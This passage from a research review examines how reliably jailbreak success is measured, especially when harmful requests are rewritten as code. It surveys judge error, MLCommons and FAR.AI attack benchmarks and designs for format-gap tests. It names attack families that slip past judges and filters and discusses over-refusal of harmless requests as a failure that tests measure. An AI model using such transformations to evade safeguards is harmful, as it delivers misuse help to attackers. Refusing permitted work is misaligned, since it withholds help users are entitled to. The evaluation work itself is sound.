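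On the transformed queries, the judges caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. These errors depended heavily on the transformation. When the harmful content was spread across the layout of a text, no judge caught more than about 26% of the unsafe responses. The median judge wrongly flagged 42% of the safe responses when the model had to reassemble a text from pieces, and 32% when it had to remove added characters. Both kinds of error can therefore be at least as large in practice as in the worked example.

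Some of these disagreements may reflect different policies rather than mistakes. Yang and colleagues count a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe even if the model doesn't endorse it, and a judge built around another policy might label it safe. Some judges may also be less accurate in Chinese.

The reference labels were less certain for encoded text too. The two encoding transformations produced 9% of the records but 78% of the disputed labels. Only 2 of the 1,076 responses to requests for code-like fields had a disputed label. Structured text may be much easier to label consistently than encoded text, although consistent labels can still be wrong.

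Changing from one ordinary language to another seems to cause less trouble. Zhou and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well their judge agreed with a person. For unsafe compliance, kappa was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in mixed text. These values are high, but each is based on only 55 to 75 responses.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic judges were less reliable on unsafe financial advice than on overt harms such as violence, and that language and style also affected their consistency. A judge's accuracy on violent prose is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a program about finance.

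### A test against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports the bleakest results on judges. The researchers collected responses from four open models to 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, sent both plainly and with four attacks. An automatic judge screened the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 itself and hired labellers for another 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. The team reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless decisions.

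People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but 78% of the responses can't have scored 3 or more, because it also reports that each higher score was less common than the one below it.

The team then tested four other judges under three kinds of changes it calls shifts. An attack can distort a model's output (attack shift), models write in different styles (model shift), and some topics are harder to judge (data shift). For attack and model shift, the team used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better than that on average. One judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Neither changing the threshold for harm nor combining the judges solved the problem, and the judges sometimes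 agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

The comparison with a coin flip applies to a difficult subset of responses. The screening removed ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognise and made up most of the original output. In the remaining responses, the judges had to separate real compliance from another judge's false alarms. Their accuracy on all responses would be much higher.

Still, an attack success rate depends on those flagged responses. The researchers corrected each attack's rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed. In one comparison, this moved an attack that relied on sampling many responses from first place to last. The correction accounts for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the screening judge missed, because nobody labelled those.

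The study did not test code or symbolic notation as a separate condition. HarmBench includes cybercrime requests, so some responses probably contained programs, but the results don't separate them from prose. The labels also wouldn't suit a study of usable code, because people scored the model's willingness to comply, so a malicious program that couldn't run still counted as harmful.

### When two success rates are comparable

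Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They consider a comparison of two rates meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately measures its probability.

They explain the first condition with a medical example. Nobody would compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, however many patients took part. They found a similar comparison in a published study of attacks, which reported 89% success for a new method when the most promising of 392 responses to each request was chosen, and 31% for an older method that was given only one response per request.

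They wrote about comparing systems and attacks, but their conditions apply equally to a prose and a code version of one request.

A tester might use a sentence to ask for a pancake recipe from a model trained to refuse such requests, then ask for the same recipe as a function, repeating each request many times. The two success rates are comparable only if success means the same thing in both, such as a response that gives a cook the quantities and steps needed to make pancakes. If the tester accepted any paragraph that mentioned batter but only functions that a computer could run, the gap between the rates would have no clear meaning. The same would be true if one version got more attempts, or if the function version left out the request for quantities.

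Scores are valid measurements only if the benchmark's requests are actually forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier benchmark had listed as prohibited political activity. They judged one a clear violation of the policy, seven borderline and two plainly allowed. Rewriting a borderline request as code could remove its context and make it look more or less acceptable. The judge also needs the same sensitivity and specificity on both forms, unless the tester corrects for the difference.

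These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the code version succeeded more often in one attempt than the prose version did in twenty, that would still be evidence of a gap, because the extra attempts could only have helped the prose version. This assumes that the judge was equally accurate on both.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

If success means producing a usable recipe, responses that comply but are useless don't count. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) showed that existing scoring methods rated jailbreaks as far more effective than people did, partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

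Their judge, StrongREJECT, records whether a response refuses (r = 1 if it does, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. Writing a and b for those two ratings:

score = (1 − r) × (a + b − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does a non-refusal with the lowest rating on both scales. A response with a = 4 and b = 3 scores 0.625. This method is much better than searching for refusal phrases, but the judge rates how specific and convincing an answer looks without testing whether it works. A pancake function with precise but absurd quantities could still score well.

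Testing whether harmful instructions work is difficult and often dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, on subjects such as maths and biology. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the answers. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy dropped by up to 92%, a loss the researchers call the jailbreak tax.

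Changing a request's form could itself lower a model's performance, by an amount that depends on the form. Li and colleagues' mechanical rewriting reduced success on harmless requests by less than five points, so the effect there seems to have been small. Pseudocode might even make some answers more accurate, for example when the task involves calculation.

Work from 2026 confirms that refusal and usefulness need separate measures. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The average success rate was 68.3% under a keyword rule that counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, 20.0% under a trained classifier, and 26.8% under a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions.

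Scores differed most for attacks that translate the request into another language, which had a success rate of 96.0% by the keyword rule and 2.7% by the StrongREJECT instructions. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The 2.7% may not be the true rate, because nobody has checked this version of the StrongREJECT judge against human labels for these attacks. This judge isn't always the strictest, since it gave one of the other attacks a success rate of 37.3% and the classifier gave it 0%.

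Yang and colleagues recorded how useful unsafe responses would be in practice. Depending on the model, 38% to 65% of them had medium or high practical value. The rest broke the policy but offered little help.

Whether an answer has to work to be harmful depends on the type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that instructions may need to be correct to help someone do harm, whereas harassment can do harm as soon as someone reads it. A function full of hate speech is harmful even if it can't run, but a broken malicious program may be useless. A judge that always or never required code to work would score some of it wrong.

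### Small samples and unstable settings

Scores would be quite uncertain even with a perfect judge. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the sources of noise in safety tests, beginning with small datasets. These typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some evaluations use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The difference between two separate sets of 150 requests with success rates near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in either direction. Matched pairs can narrow that margin, but many reported differences are smaller than 11 points.

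Technical settings also affect scores. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt template, numerical precision and filtering. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they removed the system message. If a benchmark runs prose and code through slightly different software, researchers could easily mistake a difference caused by the software for one caused by the format.

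They also compared two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses. The success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% between models, even though all four models in that comparison derived from the same one.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking around 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence. Suppose a tester did this for prose and again for code, and 80 responses in each sample were safe. The tester would easily detect a fall in specificity from 95% to 70%, but could not reliably distinguish 95% from 90%. With a true unsafe rate of 20%, that five-point difference would still add four points to the gap between the prose and code scores.

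### Benchmarks that share a name

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested whether benchmarks said to measure the same thing rank models in a similar order. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which they grouped by concept, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because the scores barely separated the models or depended too much on output formatting.

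Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, generally ranked models similarly. Rankings from different refusal benchmarks often had correlations that were near zero or negative, as did rankings from different benchmarks of bias and of unsafe content detection. A good score on one refusal benchmark therefore doesn't establish that a model would do well on another.

The scoring format explained some of the pattern. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When Desai and colleagues classified formats only by whether a language model did the scoring, a shared concept no longer predicted more similar rankings. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with tests in which models wrote out their refusals.

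Format here means how a model answers and how the tester scores it. The comparison did not include a separate category for code. Like Gringras's experiment, it is limited because the type of answer and the type of judge changed together. Desai and colleagues also warn that safety concepts may have several distinct parts, in which case weak agreement wouldn't mean the tests were badly made.

They found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. This supports the suspicion that poorer reading explains part of the rise in stereotyped answers after Li and colleagues' rewriting.

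### Whether rankings survive

Beyer and colleagues also present an argument against their own position, which is that imperfect scores might still be good enough to rank models or attacks. Machine learning has advanced for years with flawed metrics, and a large enough effect will show up even in a small, noisy test.

The judge-error formula shows when this is true. If s and c are the same for everything in the comparison, it becomes:

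observed rate = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

The observed rate then rises with the true rate whenever s + c is greater than 1, which only requires the judge to do better than chance. The order stays the same, but the differences shrink. A judge with s = 0.90 and c = 0.70 would reduce a true difference of 20 points to 12.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues fit this account. Under all three scoring methods, Vicuna has the highest average rate of unsafe responses across the eight attacks, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2. Three models are too few to prove much. The order of the attacks, however, changed with the scoring method, and translation came first under two methods and last under the third.

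Changing the form of a request is more like changing the attack than changing the model, because it alters the kind of text the judge scores. Imperfect scores are therefore more trustworthy for ranking several models on the same requests written as code than for measuring how much worse one model does when requests are written as code instead of prose.

Very large gaps can withstand this objection. For judge error alone to produce GPT-4.1 mini's 61-point rise in Li and colleagues' study, the judges would have had to wrongly flag about 70% of the safe responses to rewritten requests, far more than is consistent with the human check. Judge error can explain small gaps much more easily. A judge that wrongly flagged an extra 6% of safe Chinese responses could produce the whole increase that Zhou and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. A human check of 55 responses is too small to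 rule that out, and their statistical test can't rule it out either because it assumes the judge's labels are correct.

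## Tests of deployed systems

Researchers often test a language model alone, but most people use it in a product, where separate filters may check the request before the model reads it and the answer before the user sees it. Two recent programmes test how well safeguards withstand jailbreaks. MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared benchmarks, measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measures how hard it is to find an attack that works reliably. Neither programme isolates the effect of a request's form.

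### The resilience gap

MLCommons starts from AILuminate, its general safety benchmark. Testers send a system plain harmful requests, and a judge labels each answer safe or unsafe. They then apply known attacks to the same requests and send them again, with the same judge and grading scale. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, call the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

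The resilience gap would be a format gap if the attacks changed nothing but the form of the request.

The grades compare each system's unsafe rate with that of a reference model. A system is "Good" if its rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, "Fair" if it is up to 3 times that rate, and "Poor" if it is higher. If the reference rate is 10%, a system that gives unsafe answers to 12% of plain requests and 20% of attacked ones falls from Good to Fair.

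In version 0.5, a draft release from October 2025, Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,200 requests about 12 hazards. On average, 79.9% of answers to plain requests were safe, compared with 60.1% under attack. No model scored as well under attack as it did on plain requests. Thirty-five models dropped by at least one grade, and the other four kept theirs.

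The size of the gap depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Every technique counts equally and the weakest had almost no effect, so adding more like it would shrink the gap without making any model safer. Goel and colleagues identified the techniques only by number, so readers can't tell which of them relied on form.

### Where form fits in the taxonomy

Version 0.7, from February 2026, changed how MLCommons chooses attacks. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, regardless of the harmful topic. Its taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 narrower classes, and each attack belongs to exactly one class. Benchmark developers can use it to state which kinds of attack their benchmark covers. Without such a scheme, a model might seem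 to improve between releases only because the mix of attacks had changed.

This taxonomy has a family for attacks that change a request's form, with one category for encoded text and one for structured wrappers. None of the eight categories separates a request written in a structured form from a request for a structured answer, and tool calls are out of scope. Each attack is also classified only by its main mechanism, which hides combinations. When an attack mainly changes the form but also adds some other pressure, the result for its form category can include the effect of that pressure.

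Maple, Tapwal and colleagues published no results with the taxonomy, because they did not know how reliable their judge was for each family of attack.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported the first results in October 2026, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They tested eight open-weight models on 264 requests. They report results by category, averaged over all eight models, but withhold the category results for individual models. They left out one category because of a problem with the judge. Four categories had unsafe rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, and the highest rate was 35.7%. The two categories in the form family were at least 17 points apart, so a model's resistance to one unusual form is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Low rates are ambiguous because, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest, some models may have failed to understand the transformed requests.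 The paper reports no comprehension check that could settle this.

### Small gaps, negative gaps and the judge

The average gap was much smaller in version 1.0 than in version 0.5.

| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Plain requests | 1,200 | 264 |
| Unsafe answers to plain requests | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe answers under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |
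| Unsafe answers the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe answers the judge wrongly flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |

The models, requests, attacks and judge all changed from the earlier test, so the smaller average gap in version 1.0 is not evidence that models became safer. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. Given the overall average, this implies that the five larger models averaged near zero. Three of the larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests.

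The larger models may really be more robust, but there are other explanations. They may have misunderstood some requests, the judge may have missed harmful answers in unusual forms, or the models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Applying the same attacks to harmless requests would help check the last explanation. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say they may test this separately in future.

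The team's tuning of its attacks may also have widened the difference between small and large models by making the attacks better suited to small ones. The team chose the settings that worked best on three models, two of them small, and one of those two was also among the eight tested.

The judge's errors are a bigger problem. If it had wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers throughout version 1.0, at least that share of all answers would have counted as unsafe, even if every model had behaved perfectly. The observed rates were 11.1% and 18.7%, so the judge must have made far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the human-labelled answers used to check it. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the scores. The human-labelled answers all came from attacks and may have been unusually hard to judge.

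The same correction can at least be applied to version 0.5. It reduces the 39.9% of answers flagged under attack to a true rate of about 19%, almost the same as the 20.1% flagged on plain requests. If the judge was accurate on plain requests, nearly the whole gap disappears. This probably understates the gap, since the judge must have wrongly flagged some plain answers as well, which would make the true baseline lower. The fall in all 39 scores does not show that the gap is real, because a judge that raised more false alarms on attacked requests could lower every score.

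Maple, Tapwal and colleagues wanted later releases to include a separate check of the judge for each family of attack. Version 1.0 gives only one pair of error rates for all attacks, and the human-labelled set includes no answers to two of the attacks. Nine people labelled an initial sample of 40 answers and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but a single person labelled the other 819.

Judge error could also explain why unsafe rates varied less between hazards under attack than on plain requests. On plain requests, the rate ranged from 1.6% for violent crime to 20.3% for sexual content. Under attack, every hazard fell between 14.8% and 22.7%. Maple, Yucel and colleagues argue that attacks have the most effect where models normally refuse most often, because there are more refusals to overcome. But a judge that wrongly flagged a similar share of safe answers on every hazard would also bring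 the rates closer together. The baseline counts are also small, since 1.6% is only 3 of 192 answers.

The scoring rules handle the form of an answer better than many earlier tests did, because the judge decodes or normalises the answer where necessary and then scores its meaning. But for most hazards, an answer counts as unsafe if it gives practical help or treats the harmful request as acceptable, which includes carrying it out as a routine task. An empty program with no working steps could therefore count as unsafe, so these rates cover more than unsafe compliance.

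### A model and a product can have different gaps

MLCommons designed its procedure to test either a bare model or a complete system with filters, but both sets of results come from open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues expect systems with filters to do better and have left closed commercial systems for later releases.

In a product with filters on both sides of the model, a harmful answer reaches the user only if it gets through three stages:

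P(harmful answer delivered) = P(request passes the input filter) × P(model complies) × P(answer passes the output filter)

The second probability applies only to requests that passed the first filter, and the third only to the model's harmful answers. Suppose the model complies with 10% of the harmful requests it receives, whether they are written in prose or code, but the filters work better on prose. The input filter lets through 50% of the prose requests and 90% of the code requests, and the output filter lets through 40% of the harmful prose answers and 80% of the harmful programs.

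Prose: 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.02

Code: 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.072

The product has a format gap of 5.2 points, although the model itself has none. Conversely, a filter that works well on code can hide the gap in a model that complies far more often with requests written as code than with requests in prose.

A product test is the better guide to what an attacker could get from the service today. It reveals much less about safety training, because a user often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. The distinction matters for repairs, since retraining the model would not fix a filter that can't read code. It also matters wherever the same model runs without the filters, as an open-weight model can on anyone's computer.

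### FAR.AI's test of commercial models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading commercial models in July 2026: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The tests covered only severe misuse, in five domains: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons. The paper defines a universal attack as one that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

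The test used 1,000 attacks assembled at random from known components and 500 assembled with expert guidance. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-guided ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained a universal attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one universal attack by random search would cost an estimated total of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

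This large difference between companies is unlikely to be due to chance. But a result of zero does not prove security, as Timm and colleagues stress. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still be. An attack that worked on 70% of requests in all five domains would also not count as universal.

A broader test did find harmful answers from one of the two stronger models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An answer counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. Fable 5 gave 620 such answers, Opus 4.8 gave 1,315, and the newer Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, over hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. These results are compatible with those of Timm and colleagues, who looked for attacks that work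 reliably on a narrow range of severe harms and left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. The red-team study counted individual successes on a much wider range of harms and included adaptive attacks, which accounted for most of the remaining weakness.

The weights of the four models FAR.AI tested are not public, so outsiders can reach them only through a service that may add its own filters. As in any product test, the strong results for Claude and GPT could therefore come from the models, the filters or both. Timm and colleagues recommend screening requests, the model's reasoning and its answers separately, so that one check can catch what another misses.

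The counts also can't show how much form contributed, because an attack may combine an unusual form with several other features. If the other components of the random attacks vary independently of form, comparing random attacks with and without a particular form could estimate how much that form adds on average. This wouldn't work for the expert attacks, because experts choose components they expect to work well together.

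### What developers could report

Developers can more easily separate these causes, because they can record where each request stopped and run the same test with the filters switched off. The results belong naturally in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its safety tests. A single jailbreak score there would leave open the same questions as an outside test of the product.

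Cisco, which sells AI security products, proposes in *Proprietary Problems* (2026) that organisations publish attack success rates for each family of strategies with every model release. It also recommends that they review by hand any model whose results differ by more than 15 points between testing regimes. Cisco argues that common benchmarks, including AILuminate, test only one exchange at a time and so understate the risk from persistent attackers.

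Reporting results by strategy would be an improvement, but it would not separate them by form, because the same strategy can use a sentence or a data structure and can ask for a paragraph, a program or a tool call. To report on form, a developer would need separate figures for the request, the answer and the action, each with and without filters. For tool calls, the figures would also have to show whether a filter stopped the call before it ran.

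## What a dedicated benchmark must control for

A model that gives more unsafe answers in code than in prose may have weaker safeguards in code, or it may be more willing to answer everything in code. The rewriting may also have changed what the requests ask for, or made the prompts longer or harder to refuse. The judge may have misread the programs, or the difference may be due to chance. A small gap is ambiguous too, since the model may not have understood the code. Earlier experiments each controlled for some of these explanations, but none controlled for all.

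### Four cells instead of two

The core of the design is to send harmful and harmless requests in both forms. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart of the same form and difficulty. This gives four cells, and in each one the tester measures the share of requests the model carries out. For harmful requests, that share is the rate of unsafe compliance.

The table shows four invented models. All of them carry out 10% of the harmful requests in prose.

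| Model | Harmful, prose | Harmful, code | Harmless, prose | Harmless, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 75% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 95% | 3% |

Models A and B have the same format gap, 10 percentage points. But A handles harmless requests almost equally well in both forms, so its safeguards seem to be weaker in code. B refuses many harmless requests in prose and far fewer in code, so it may just be more willing to answer anything in code. If H is the share of harmful requests carried out, B the share of harmless ones, and p and c stand for prose and code, the comparison is:

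difference = (H_c − H_p) − (B_c − B_p)

This gives 11 points for model A and −5 for model B. A rise from 10% to 20% is not the same as a rise from 75% to 90%, and a model that already answers 99% of harmless requests can hardly answer more. The tester should therefore publish all four rates as well as the difference. Llama-2-7b's large gap on TechHazardQA could fit either pattern, because Banerjee and colleagues sent no harmless requests for pseudocode.

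The harmless cells show that models C and D should not rank first, although they would in any ranking based only on harmful requests in code. Suppose C refuses nearly everything written as code, while D tries to answer but misunderstands. Their rates would look alike, so the tester also has to record whether each failed response was a refusal or an irrelevant answer.

### Harmless requests that match the harmful ones

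The harmless cells are useful only if they contain requests that a cautious model might refuse. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 such questions, 25 in each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, some ask about violence in video games, and some ask for private details about fictional characters. They then made small edits to produce 200 clearly unsafe questions, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". With both sets, a benchmark can identify models that refuse too many safe questions as well as models that answer everything.

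Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the rates were 14% and 15.6%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also answered even the most dangerous unsafe ones. These models date from 2023, so the rates matter less now than the explanation. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts to particular words regardless of what the question means.

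A model could also overfit to superficial features of a program. For example, it might refuse any function with an alarming name, even one that closes a frozen application. A benchmark for code therefore needs harmless programs with both alarming and ordinary names.

XSTest can't fill the harmless cells as it stands. Every item is a single English sentence, so someone would have to write the coded versions. Its scoring also counts any direct attempt at an answer, however inaccurate, as full compliance, so a high score doesn't show that the model understood the question.

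Zhou and colleagues combined XSTest with a separate list of harmful requests, which also leaves the harmful and harmless requests mismatched in topic. If the harmful requests are mostly about software and the harmless ones mostly about history, putting both into code could affect them differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject avoids this problem.

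*Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes pairs of prompts about the same named event or institution, in which the harmless prompt is a request for a factual explanation and the harmful one is a request for advocacy or persuasion. A model can't tell these apart by topic alone. However, explaining and persuading are different tasks, and one may be easier to express as a program. A test of form should therefore use pairs in which both prompts require the same kind of output, such as a plan, a message or a calculation.

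Some benchmarks already include harmless counterparts to their harmful requests. *Membrane* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, used the ones that come with AgentHarm. HarmBench has none, so a language model wrote them and people checked them. The same model also served as attacker and judge. A new benchmark should give these jobs to different models or people, since a model that writes a borderline "harmless" request may miss the problem when it judges the answer.

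### Changing the form and nothing else

The tester should verify that each rewritten request still asks for the same thing before giving it to any model. Zhou and colleagues checked this, but they acknowledge that the judge that rated intent also scored the answers, so one misunderstanding could affect both. Instead, two people who can read code could independently compare each pair. If they reject the coded version of a request, the prose version has to be removed too, so that both sets contain the same requests.

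A benchmark must also check that its prose originals are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that models had answered 31% to 52% of the time without any attack. Some were ordinary questions, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A request like this can count as a failure in both forms, which raises both failure rates without showing the effect of form.

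Coded prompts also tend to be longer, and length may matter by itself. In an exploratory analysis, *The Instability of Safety* found that models' decisions were somewhat less consistent on prompts with several sentences. To control for length, the tester can write prose versions about as long as the coded ones, or compare the two forms within narrow length ranges. *Safety for Whom?* takes the second approach, comparing refusal rates for two sets of prompts in four length ranges.

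The prose and coded prompts should give the model an equal opportunity to refuse. If the prose prompt leaves the answer open but the coded prompt demands a completed function, the coded prompt discourages refusal for a reason that has little to do with code. One solution is to add the same sentence to both prompts saying that the model may decline. Running the test with and without that sentence would also help to distinguish failures caused by competing objectives from those caused by mismatched generalisation.

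Canonicalising responses before scoring was simple for Li and colleagues because their rewriting rule had an exact inverse. For a program, a person or model could instead write a plain description, and the judge could score that in place of the code. The description might add steps the program lacks, turning an empty outline into a usable plan, so people should compare a sample of the descriptions with the original programs.

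Humans need to check the judge's labels separately for each form, because a difference in its errors between forms can create a gap in the results. If the judge labels close to 95% of safe answers correctly, measuring that share to within about 3 points takes human labels for roughly 200 safe answers in each form. Unsafe answers need their own sample, which takes longer to collect when a model rarely gives them.

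### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark sends 400 harmful requests to a model once in prose and once in code, with all of these controls in place.

| | Safe in code | Unsafe in code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in prose | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| Unsafe in prose | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The model gives unsafe answers to 40 of the 400 requests in prose (10%) and to 80 in code (20%), so the format gap is 10 percentage points. It fails on 20 requests only in prose, 60 only in code, and 20 in both, so 100 requests (25%) get an unsafe answer in at least one format.

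McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce this gap. Only the 80 requests with different results in the two forms count, and if form made no difference, we would expect about 40 of them to fail only in prose and 40 only in code. With b requests that failed only in prose and c that failed only in code, the statistic is:

(c − b)² / (c + b) = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests and a value of 20 or more in fewer than one in 50,000. When few requests change, an exact version of the test, which treats each change like a coin toss, is more reliable.

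A 95% confidence interval shows the size of the effect, which the statistic doesn't measure. Here the interval runs from about 5.7 to 14.3 percentage points. Two unrelated sets of 400 requests with the same failure rates would have given a slightly wider interval, from 5.1 to 14.9.

With the same 10-point gap, the union could have been as low as 20%, if every request that worked in prose had also worked in code, or as high as 30%, if none had. Developers need the gap to decide how much to worry about code, and the union to know how many harmful aims an attacker could achieve with either form.

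### Adding the comprehension check

Some of the 320 safe results in code may only mean that the model couldn't understand the request. The tester can check this with the benign counterparts. If the model carries out the benign counterpart of a request in code, it can probably understand the harmful request too. If it refuses the counterpart, the tester can ask a neutral question about the counterpart's content in a separate conversation.

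Suppose the model understands the coded form of 300 requests, including all 80 that failed in code and 30 of the 40 that failed in prose.

| | Requests | Unsafe in prose | Unsafe in code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood in code | 300 | 30 (10%) | 80 (26.7%) | +16.7 points |
| Not understood in code | 100 | 10 (10%) | 0 (0%) | −10 points |
| All | 400 | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) | +10 points |

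The overall gap is smaller because it averages two opposite effects. The code made the model less safe on requests it understood, and safer on the rest because it couldn't act on them.

The tester should report both figures. The 10-point gap measures what happens if someone sends all of these requests to the current model. The 16.7-point gap is a better guide to how well the safeguards work in code and to what might happen when a later model can read every request. If that model answered unsafely at the same rate across all 400 requests, it would give about 107 unsafe answers in code instead of 80.

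This forecast assumes that the 100 requests the model didn't understand resemble the other 300. The prose results offer some support, since 10% failed in both groups. If the prose rates had differed greatly, the larger gap might have come partly from which requests the model understood.

How the tester checks comprehension can also distort the larger figure. If the tester looked for evidence of understanding in the responses to the harmful requests, most short refusals would be excluded, and the failure rate in code could approach 100%. Checking comprehension on the benign counterparts avoids this problem, provided that the tester sets the standard for understanding before seeing the results for the harmful requests.

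### Repeated runs

In the example, the tester sent each request once in each form. Some requests would probably get a different result if sent again. This randomness tends to cancel out in the gap but inflates the union, so the 25% is hard to interpret without knowing the union for two attempts in prose. That union would be 10% if the same 40 requests failed both times, but 19% if every request had an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt.

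Repeating a request can greatly increase its chance of success. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers very random, and 83% succeeded at least once. The strongest jailbreak in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition.

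The number of runs needed depends on the temperature. *The Instability of Safety* reports that, in four small open models, the safety label changed across five repeats at temperature 0 for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 13% to 24%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the result from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Three runs at temperature 1 raised the match to about 95%.

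Requests for copyrighted material were by far the least stable, so the noise floor depends on the topic as well as the settings. A benchmark has to measure its own noise floor for each model and each form.

Repeating a request gives a better estimate for that request, but it doesn't increase the number of different requests tested. If a benchmark runs 400 requests five times each, a confidence interval that treats the 2,000 results as independent will usually be too narrow. The same applies when one template generates hundreds of similar prompts.

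### Forms the developer has not seen

Once a form is published, developers can train a model on it. The model may then do well in that form without becoming safer in others, so the benchmark also needs forms that developers haven't seen.

Harmless items have the same problem. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents a training method that reduces over-refusal, but it uses XSTest's 250 safe prompts in both training and evaluation. Its XSTest score can't show whether the improvement extends to new prompts, so that evidence has to come from the other benchmarks in its evaluation.

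Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, provide a useful model for separating public and held-out tests. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to improve small open models with problems such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks whose names they knew but whose test items they didn't. A separate benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

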